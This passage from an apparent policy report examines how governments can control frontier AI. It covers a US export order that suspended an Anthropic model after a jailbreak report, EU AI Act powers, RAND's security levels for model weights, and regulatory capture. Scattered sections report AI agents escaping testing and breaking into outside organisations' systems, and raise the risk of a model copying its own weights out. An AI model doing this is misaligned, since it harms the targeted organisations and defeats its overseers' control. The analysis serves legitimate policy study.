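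Other evidence suggests experts had little influence. NDTV names seven officials who took part in the talks, including Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross. None of them was from CAISI. Nearly 80 technical experts and chief executives signed an open letter asking the government to revoke the order. Moussouris, who had read the Amazon report, said it should never have led to export controls.

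Some officials with technical knowledge probably looked at the jailbreak. But only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, which is very little time to compare Fable 5 with weaker models. The government gave Anthropic no written findings at the time, so neither the company nor the public could check whether officials based the order on the tests or decided on it beforehand.

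### Voluntary review with a threat behind it

The White House's June executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up secret tests of hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for early access to models. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic only ten days after the order was issued.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days of early access and that some people in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order allows 30 days, which is probably enough for a set of prepared tests but short for studying a model that behaves in unexpected ways. By then the developer will also have used the model internally, perhaps for months.

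Anthropic released Fable 5 before the formal scheme existed, but it had let the US government and others test its safeguards in the weeks before. According to thezvi, it had also told officials of its plans, and nobody had objected. FOX Business reports that officials had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the order. Anthropic may have followed the procedure as well as anyone could and still misjudged how much cooperation the government expected.

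The export order made the voluntary scheme harder to refuse. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between the United States and Europe, argues that the order turned voluntary review into required oversight. Kessler largely agreed. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI let the government preview its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July.

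A threat like this takes the government little effort and works quickly, but it depends on companies not testing the law in court. It also works only on models that an American company runs on its own computers. Lutnick could not switch off Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws that had alarmed him.

### The summer's breaches

Neither the June order nor the export letter covered the year's most alarming events, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. The break-ins happened during testing, so a review in the 30 days before release would have come too late. The American public learned of them because the two companies chose to disclose them.

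Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that by October Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for digital technologies, had also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. The AI agents involved had attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

The June order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal data much better than it fits an accident in a test, because the main federal law against hacking generally requires that someone intended to get into a computer without permission.

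The White House accord of 29 September came closer to addressing the problem because it called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, where they could see how a company sets up its tests. But the accord has no penalties, so a company that shut its evaluators out would lose the government's goodwill and perhaps nothing else. Congress added none because opponents blocked the bill in the Senate.

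The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could add to what the government knows, because the commission can compel companies to hand over documents. The commission is less able to change how companies test models, because it would normally have to show that a company had deceived people, treated them unfairly or harmed competition. Poor test security does not fit easily under any of these.

### The European Union's slower powers

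The European Union has the broadest binding rules on frontier models of any democratic government. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* explains.

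Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model itself and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn from the market.

The maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% figure often cited in press reports applies to other violations, such as using AI in ways the Act bans outright. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion, about what Anthropic spent on computing every month in the first half of 2026. A fine that large would hurt, but a company that believed it was months from a decisive lead might consider it worth paying.

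Both companies told the Commission about their July breaches before they told the public. In October Virkkunen called a meeting of the Commission's panel of scientific experts, which includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. On the panel's advice, the Commission sent both companies questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU.

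Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, although the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers. The EU took more than four months to get close to a formal investigation, while Lutnick stopped a model in about a day. The Commission first consulted its experts, put its questions in writing and gave the companies time to answer.

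#### Research and testing

The companies may argue that the Act does not apply to the breaches. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market. This exclusion is sensible because developers have to be able to find out what a dangerous model can do before they sell it. Some lawyers conclude that models still in testing are outside the Act altogether.

A Commission official read the Act differently, telling Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official says this happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

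The official's reading is sensible as policy, because an AI agent's attack harms an organisation whether or not the agent was on sale, but it is less secure as law. The Act's exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which may help the Commission, but that phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory, not accidental escapes. The companies' argument would be weaker for any model already on sale when they tested it. They could also point out that the breaches they disclosed in July came before the Commission could enforce the rules, although the duties already applied.

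Even if the Commission wins, its reading would let it punish a company after a model escaped but give it no clear right to inspect the test beforehand. A state that wants to prevent escapes needs access to the laboratory while the model is still in development. The September accord calls for this access but provides no way to enforce it.

#### Companies based abroad

The Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there to deal with the authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties.

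The EU's power over these companies comes from its market. It can ban the sale of a model to Europeans, and because it calculates fines from worldwide turnover, a company cannot reduce them by booking its sales elsewhere. But European officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas, and they would struggle to collect a large fine from a company with few assets in Europe if it refused to pay and left. A developer could also keep a new model out of Europe, which would leave the Commission with little power over it, even though an agent running on American computers could still attack a European hospital.

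Using the power may also harm the EU. President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that the investigations could worsen relations. The June order showed that Europe also depends on American AI companies. When Lutnick's letter cut off Fable 5, Europeans lost access overnight, and the EU could not use the AI Act to make Anthropic restore it.

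### Having a power and using it well

Regulators did much better on some of the four questions about control than on others.

| Measure | Can the state find out? | Can it stop a model? | Can it direct the work? | Does it answer for its actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 | Partly; it relied on Amazon's tip | Yes, within about a day | Slightly, through Anthropic's promises | Poorly; private letter, no written findings |
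| June executive order | Yes, if developers take part | Only by threat | No | Poorly; secret tests |
| September accord | Yes, if companies admit evaluators | No | No | Poorly; no law behind it |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but probably not during testing | Yes, within the EU; not yet used | No | Well; published law, with appeal to the courts |

The export order worked about as fast as an owner's command could have, but the decision to issue it appears to have been a bad one. On the public evidence, Lutnick stopped Fable 5 over something that much weaker models could also do. He also stopped Mythos 5, although the report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5.

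Public ownership would not have prevented that mistake. An official in charge of a public laboratory could have misread the same report and given the same order. No company would then have had a reason to publish its own tests, and there would probably have been no letter for Bloomberg to print. One advantage of a public laboratory is that its engineers could have explained the finding before anyone acted, if the official had asked them.

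Clear standards would help a regulator more. Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Under the current proposal, the rating depends on how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it.

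The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first part of the scale, since weaker models did the same things. It would probably score low on the second, because it did only one kind of task, and on the third, because the researchers had to do several steps by hand. It would score high on the fourth, since almost anyone might type "fix this code". A regulator using the scale would have had reason to ask the company to fix the problem, but not to withdraw the model. The drawback is that companies are writing the standard governments would judge them by. CAISI or the Commission would need to check the scale against real attacks before relying on it.

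Rozenshtein, like Anthropic, wants Congress to set standards and a defined process before officials switch models on and off again. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though his bureau was asking for a 147% increase in its enforcement budget.

A good law would have to let officials act with some of the speed Lutnick had. thezvi, who thought the order foolish, still believes that the White House should be able to get a model taken down in an emergency and that Anthropic should have complied at once. Congress could let officials suspend a model for a few days on their own judgement, then require them to show a court written test results or lift the suspension. Even a few days offline could seriously hurt a company, but Anthropic lost nearly three weeks under an order with no time limit.

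## Who protects the models better, states or companies

An order to suspend a model, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, works only while the developer holds every copy. Anyone who had already stolen the weights could keep running the model. Any government that wants to control frontier AI, whether it owns the models or regulates them, therefore needs someone to guard the weights well.

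### What thieves want

The weights are the most obvious target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, notes that GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Someone with a copy of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Frontier models fill terabytes of storage, so a developer can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model over the network. Anthropic described limits of this kind in May 2025, along with a system that requires two people to authorise sensitive actions. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about limiting data transfer. Some thought the limits would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought the limits would severely harm it and still not stop thieves.

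A limit on network traffic doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, so a developer also has to vet its staff and secure its buildings. Know-how is harder to protect than weights. A later RAND report points out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company cannot secure them all in one place. A researcher who changes jobs takes some of this knowledge along.

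A model might also steal itself by copying its weights to an outside computer. It would be an insider, with access that no burglar has. Developers can reduce this danger by limiting what a model can reach, for instance by running its experiments on machines with no connection to the weights or the internet. The summer's break-ins showed that such limits can easily fail.

### RAND's five security levels

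RAND's 2024 report gave companies and governments a common scale for how well model weights are protected from theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. They estimated which attackers could use each one, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

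| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND suggests |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers of security |
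| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A strong defence in one area does not make up for a weak one elsewhere. A company with excellent encryption can still have its model stolen if someone has left a second copy on a poorly guarded server. Some attack tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

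The experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels but much less about the highest two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The upper half of the scale therefore rests on informed judgement, which no one has tested against a real attack by a state that made it a top priority.

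*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes what the top security level would require. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer's network would have no connection to the outside world. The computers that hold the weights would form a smaller enclave within that network, inside a single building, and would run only code that the developer had tested and signed. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present in the sensitive areas at all times, and shielding around the computers would block the faint radio signals that a spy could use to reconstruct data.

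The chips should also protect the models' weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the computer's main processor to do this. Chip designers need years to add such features, so developers need to request them well before any theft.

### Where the companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post from mid-2026, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3, which should stop a criminal gang but not a determined state. This is an outsider's estimate, but it fits Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025), which described the company's new measures as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. (ASL is Anthropic's own scale, and its numbers do not match RAND's SL numbers.) *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of the companies' plans, found that Anthropic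 was then the only company that said it wanted to protect its models against states, and that it did not seem to be on track to do so.

Everyday security practice can be worse than the policy. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that some model weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops. RAND's measures rule this out from SL2 upwards.

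Anthropic has published more about its plans than most companies. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built a prototype to test how much extreme security would slow its researchers down, though it had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. But it also thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so they may become much more attractive to steal before the improvements are finished.

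On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei thinks other companies would find a similar number if they used AI to look. The figure shows a serious effort, but also that a company that takes security seriously had thousands of weaknesses in its systems.

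### What only a state can supply

A company can buy much of this protection. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate that a laboratory could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and the active support of national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities* has several authors who work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and who would profit if governments followed their advice. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with the conflict in mind.

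The clearest thing a company lacks is intelligence about attackers. A spy agency may know which foreign unit is preparing an operation and what tools it uses, while the company knows only about the attempts it detects. Agencies that break into foreign networks could also test a laboratory's defences by attacking them with methods that private testers do not have.

A state can also vet people much more thoroughly. A normal company check covers criminal records and past jobs. An investigation for an American security clearance also looks at a person's debts, foreign contacts and drug use, and lying to the investigators can be a crime. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version with a long disclosure form, but they doubt it would be enough against the attackers they have in mind.

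The state also has secure sites, such as the Energy Department's, and counterintelligence officers who can act against foreign recruiters. Only the state can credibly threaten another state with retaliation. In Gekker and colleagues' survey of experts, a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI ranked as the top priority.

A government can help protect AI models without owning them. The US government already gives clearances to employees of private defence companies, and it could warn a private laboratory about a spy as easily as a public one. It would have to trust the company with secrets, which may be difficult if the two are fighting in court, as Anthropic and the Pentagon are.

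### The record of states

The secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which supporters of a national project often cite, failed against the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. Los Alamos was a remote, fenced site where censors read the mail, yet at least four people there spied for the Soviet Union. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy in August 1949, perhaps a year or two sooner than it could have managed alone. Fuchs confessed in 1950, but prosecutors never charged another of the spies, Theodore Hall, and historians did not identify a fourth, Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

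The United States has also failed to protect the records it uses to vet people. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken data on about 22 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Many of the files came from background investigations and listed people's debts, relatives, foreign contacts and psychological treatment. A foreign intelligence service could use such a file to decide whom to bribe or blackmail. Vetting AI researchers the same way would create similar files on them.

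The most relevant failure may be the leak of hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), because the tools were dangerous software, easy to copy and impossible to recall. A group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in 2016. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue, but many organisations had not installed it. Within weeks of publication, someone had built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. RAND reports that WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. NotPetya, a destructive program that also used EternalBlue, caused more than $10 billion of damage.

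The NSA is presumably one of the hardest organizations in the world to steal from, so its failure to protect its hacking tools is evidence against the idea that a government can keep a dangerous file secure. The CIA also lost hacking tools, which a former employee took and WikiLeaks published in 2017.

### The record of companies

Companies have lost models and secrets too, though nobody has shown that an AI model stolen from a company has caused harm on the scale of NotPetya. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. It cites a Meta language model that leaked in 2023, which the company had shared with approved researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024.

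Insiders have also stolen know-how. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including designs for the company's custom hardware. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology. According to the New York Times, OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the FBI.

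Anthropic had several security lapses within a few weeks in 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a misconfigured website revealed its Mythos model early, and that the company then accidentally exposed its programming tool's source code. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day of its limited release. Reaching a model through its normal interface is less serious than copying its weights, because the company can cut off access, but the group still got past a restriction that Anthropic had imposed on purpose.

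Counting these cases can't show whether states or companies protect models better, because the two records differ too much. Governments have kept valuable secrets for decades while rival states spent fortunes trying to steal them. Companies have had models worth that effort for only a few years. RAND adds that most advanced attackers remain in a system for years before anyone notices, and that most of the largest state operations never become public. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that spies have already penetrated all the frontier laboratories. If this is right, the companies' record is much worse than it looks.

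The two records also overlap. The hackers who stole data from the Office of Personnel Management got in with a password stolen from a private contractor, and Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance secrets in 2013, worked for another. A public AI laboratory would probably depend on contractors too, and would certainly need commercial chips and software. Each case involved a trusted person or supplier, and a laboratory would have both whether a government or a company owned it.

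### One guarded site

A national project could bring all the model weights to one place, with fewer entry points and fewer staff with access, and the best security staff could all work there. It would also help with a problem that no company can solve alone. If several laboratories have nearly equal models, a thief needs to steal from only the least secure one.

Suppose each of four companies has an independent 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A single site with the same 10% chance would be much safer. Rival states would direct all their effort at that site, but the country would be worse off only if this raised their chance of success above 34%.

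This calculation uses invented numbers and treats every theft as equally bad. A single project that combined the best people, chips and methods might be well ahead of any of the four companies, so a thief would gain more from it. Sabotage would also do more damage to a single project, because destroying its only laboratory would stop the whole programme, whereas an attack on one of four companies would leave three. A government that added a public laboratory to the existing private ones would have five sites to protect instead of four.

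Los Alamos also shows that guarding a single site does not limit what insiders can learn. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, let the scientists discuss their work freely across the laboratory because he thought they would solve problems faster, although the army would have preferred to keep each group ignorant of the others' work. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs therefore learned a great deal that he did not need for his own work. An AI laboratory would face the same choice between faster research and tighter secrecy, however well its site was guarded.

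### Secrecy and racing

Secrecy makes theft harder, because a spy who does not know which building holds the weights or how the network works has to find out, which takes time and risks detection. Companies use secrecy for this reason too. Anthropic removes some details of its protections from its public roadmap and shows the full version only to its full-time staff, its board and the trust that oversees the company.

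But secrecy also keeps out people who could find faults. In 2026 outside testers found gaps in one leading company's monitoring of its own AI agents. A laboratory closed to outsiders might have kept missing such gaps. Microsoft could not fix the flaw behind EternalBlue while the NSA kept it secret. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI companies already learn too little from one another's incidents, so the same attack can succeed twice. A classified laboratory could share even less with private developers unless the developers' staff had clearances.

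A state could let a few outsiders with security clearances examine its models, much as companies let outsiders in under confidentiality agreements. This would preserve some independent checking, but a researcher who found a serious problem might be unable to tell the public or ask colleagues elsewhere to confirm it. Companies can also silence researchers, but they usually cannot have them imprisoned for speaking.

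A state that skips safeguards to win a race may skip security checks too. During the war the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that Fuchs was safe and did not investigate him thoroughly themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless government project could harm national security more than leaving development to companies would.

Companies also race. Anthropic postponed the first phase of its work on isolated networks from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. But it later delayed a valuable model, partly for security reasons. A government laboratory might find such a delay harder to announce if it had promised the president victory over China.

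### The defence-contractor model

The state could try to get the same protection by making private laboratories meet its standards, as it does with companies that build weapons. American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171, which cover matters such as login access, encryption, staff screening and records of user activity. They must also report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

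For years most contractors graded their own security. A perfect score is 110, each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, and the lowest possible score is −203. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, 87% scored below 70. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells help with these requirements, so it had an interest in finding low scores. But some contractors have plainly misjudged or misreported their security. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, gave itself 104 in 2021. A consultant later put its score at −142, and the company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the government's claims.

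In early 2018, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of material on undersea warfare, including plans for a new anti-ship missile, from a US Navy contractor, the Washington Post reported. The contractor had kept this sensitive material on an unclassified network.

The Pentagon has since tightened its system by introducing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began to phase in in November 2025. Outside assessors check many contractors, while government assessors check those with the most sensitive unclassified work, which must meet 24 further requirements. A frontier AI laboratory could pass even this highest level and still be unprepared for an attack by a leading state, because RAND lists SP 800-171 and the highest CMMC level among the measures for only SL3.

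RAND wants SL5 protection to be equivalent to the rules for the most restricted Top Secret information. Private companies can meet those rules too, since defence firms with the right clearances design secret aircraft and satellites in guarded rooms that the government inspects and approves. This precedent suggests that a state can demand very high security from a company it does not own, although a computing centre with hundreds of thousands of chips is much larger than a design team in a guarded room.

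AI companies would probably do better than the contractors' poor scores suggest. The Pentagon has to watch tens of thousands of firms, many of them small workshops without a security specialist. It could inspect a handful of rich frontier laboratories far more closely, but the inspectors would need to be good. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Meta blamed one of the 2026 agent breaches on a misconfiguration during a test by Irregular, a company that specializes in AI security.

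A bigger difference is that the threat of losing government contracts gives the state less power over AI companies. A missile maker that loses its Pentagon contracts may have no other customers, but Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business and still held its record share sale nine months later. Security rules for AI would therefore have to apply by law to every frontier developer, whether or not it sells to the government.

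Current American rules do not go that far. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September calls for companies to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' own safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Anthropic's proposed federal law would add binding security requirements for weights and civil penalties for false statements, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. The penalties would be useful against a company that overrated its own security as much as MORSECORP did.

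A law would also have to define good security. Gekker and colleagues want standards that an inspector can measure, such as how quickly a company detects an intruder, because a duty to "adequately protect" weights lets each company decide what counts as adequate. They also think the government should share the cost. A company that protects itself against a foreign state pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

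A state laboratory would still have one advantage over companies, because it would not need customers. RAND points out that commercial models have to be available online, so a company cannot isolate them completely. A state laboratory could isolate its best model and accept the lost revenue, but it would have the same problem as the companies if it offered that model to the public.

A regulator could get part of this advantage by setting stricter security rules for unreleased models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies start by giving stronger protection to risky models that only their own staff use, such as versions without safeguards, and suggests a minimum close to SL4. A law requiring this would slow the companies' research somewhat, but it would not force them to withdraw anything they sell, because no outside customer needs access to those models.

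## Which arrangement is easier to capture

Strict security rules for AI companies do little good if the agency that enforces them sides with the companies. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Politicians can also capture an agency by using it for private ends, such as rewarding a donor, punishing a critic or hiding bad news before an election. A new government that changes an agency's policy, even unwisely, has not captured it, because voters elected that government to make policy. It can be hard to tell political capture from an ordinary change of policy, because officials who misuse an agency will claim to be serving the public.

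### How industries capture regulators

The economist George Stigler published the classic theory of capture in 1971. He argued that industries usually want regulation and shape it for their own benefit, while many people at the time assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. Industries want regulation, in his account, because a state can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, such as paying them subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back rival products and fixing prices. In return, an organised industry can offer politicians votes and money.

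The public usually loses this contest because each person has so little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $5 each and gives five companies $100 million each. Hardly anyone would study the rule to save $5, but all five companies would hire lobbyists. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier ones. Limits tended to be lower where the railways carried freight over short distances and so had more business to lose to trucks.

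The imbalance may be worse for AI safety, because the future victims of an accident do not know they will be victims and so cannot organise. Ball points out that groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. Lawyers, hospitals, schools and media companies could lose business to AI, and they are well organised too. They might press the regulator to forbid uses of AI that would benefit everyone else.

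Researchers disagree about how much to count as capture. Dickinson uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That would include a company persuading an agency to correct a real mistake. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count industry influence as capture only when it results in a policy that harms the public interest. Their definition is more useful here, because regulators of frontier AI have to talk to the companies and will sometimes be right to agree with them.

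### What AI policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included academics, think-tank staff and people who had worked in Congress. Most were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

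| Route | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Warning officials that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for laboratories and research centres |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Claiming that only people who build AI understand its risks |
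| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsoring articles and events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to candidates who oppose regulation |

The counts measure in how many interviews each route came up as important, not how much it changed any policy, and the sample was small and not random. Still, the answers differ from Stigler's theory. Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors. One expert said that regulatory barriers hardly matter to newcomers when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

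Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They spoke before the companies spent heavily on elections and before any government had enforced rules on general-purpose AI. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a more recent study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, takes a harsher view and accuses governments of complicity.

Companies can also capture officials through the prospect of a job. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to offend it. One interviewee expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. Companies also pay for some technical posts in government that would otherwise have no funding. The experts in these posts can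 be very useful to legislators, who may not notice that their advisers share the industry's assumptions.

An agency that depends on a company's expertise may defer to it even if nobody offers a job or a donation. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating the military about its own statistics. Borrowing staff from companies would bring in expertise, but von Knebel, in a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, notes that it raises worries about people moving back and forth between government and industry.

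A public laboratory could lend experts to the regulator, but its suppliers would have reasons to lobby for a bigger laboratory, whether or not that made AI safer. Nvidia would probably sell it chips, and the contractor running it would want its contract renewed.

### What AI companies spent in 2026

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. All three were quarterly records for the companies, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in the title comes from a watchdog group, the Project On Government Oversight, and exceeds the total the companies reported. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods.

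Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, almost twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost three times as much. Older technology companies spend as much or more. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

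These are tiny amounts for such companies. Anthropic's record quarter of lobbying cost about as much as one hour of its computing in the first half of 2026. Not all of the lobbying opposes regulation. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute says that the companies want government support for their industry as much as they want to deter rules. A state that subsidised or built AI would have more of that support to give.

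Far more money goes into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave to allied political groups before the November midterms. The center campaigns for limits on such spending. Much of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must not coordinate with candidates.

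Leading the Future, one of the two main networks, favours a single, light set of national rules. It has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The other, Public First, supports stricter oversight and has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, although Anthropic has barred some of its money from use in elections. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February.

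Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York state legislator. He lost in June. Even if the money did not decide the result, other legislators may have concluded that regulating AI is dangerous for their careers.

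But by late October, only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Campaign experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. The money probably works best when voters don't know where it comes from. Many of the advertisements never mention AI, and Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

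Stigler's theory works best for an industry whose firms want the same things from government. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about regulation, so each has a reason to expose the other's influence. They are less likely to do so where their interests coincide, such as on cheap electricity for data centres. A public laboratory would also be exposed to the influence of election money, because the same legislators would vote on its budget.

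### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once gave a single agency the job of developing, promoting and policing a dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology, and barred private companies from using atomic energy commercially. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that Congress put secrecy and weapons first. Walker and Wellock are historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

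Congress ended the monopoly in 1954, mainly because it feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. Private companies could now build and own reactors with a license from the AEC. The AEC therefore had to make weapons, encourage the new industry and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock conclude that one agency could not do all three. A year after the law passed, AEC commissioner Willard Libby said that the great hazard was "unnecessary regulation" that would kill nuclear power at birth.

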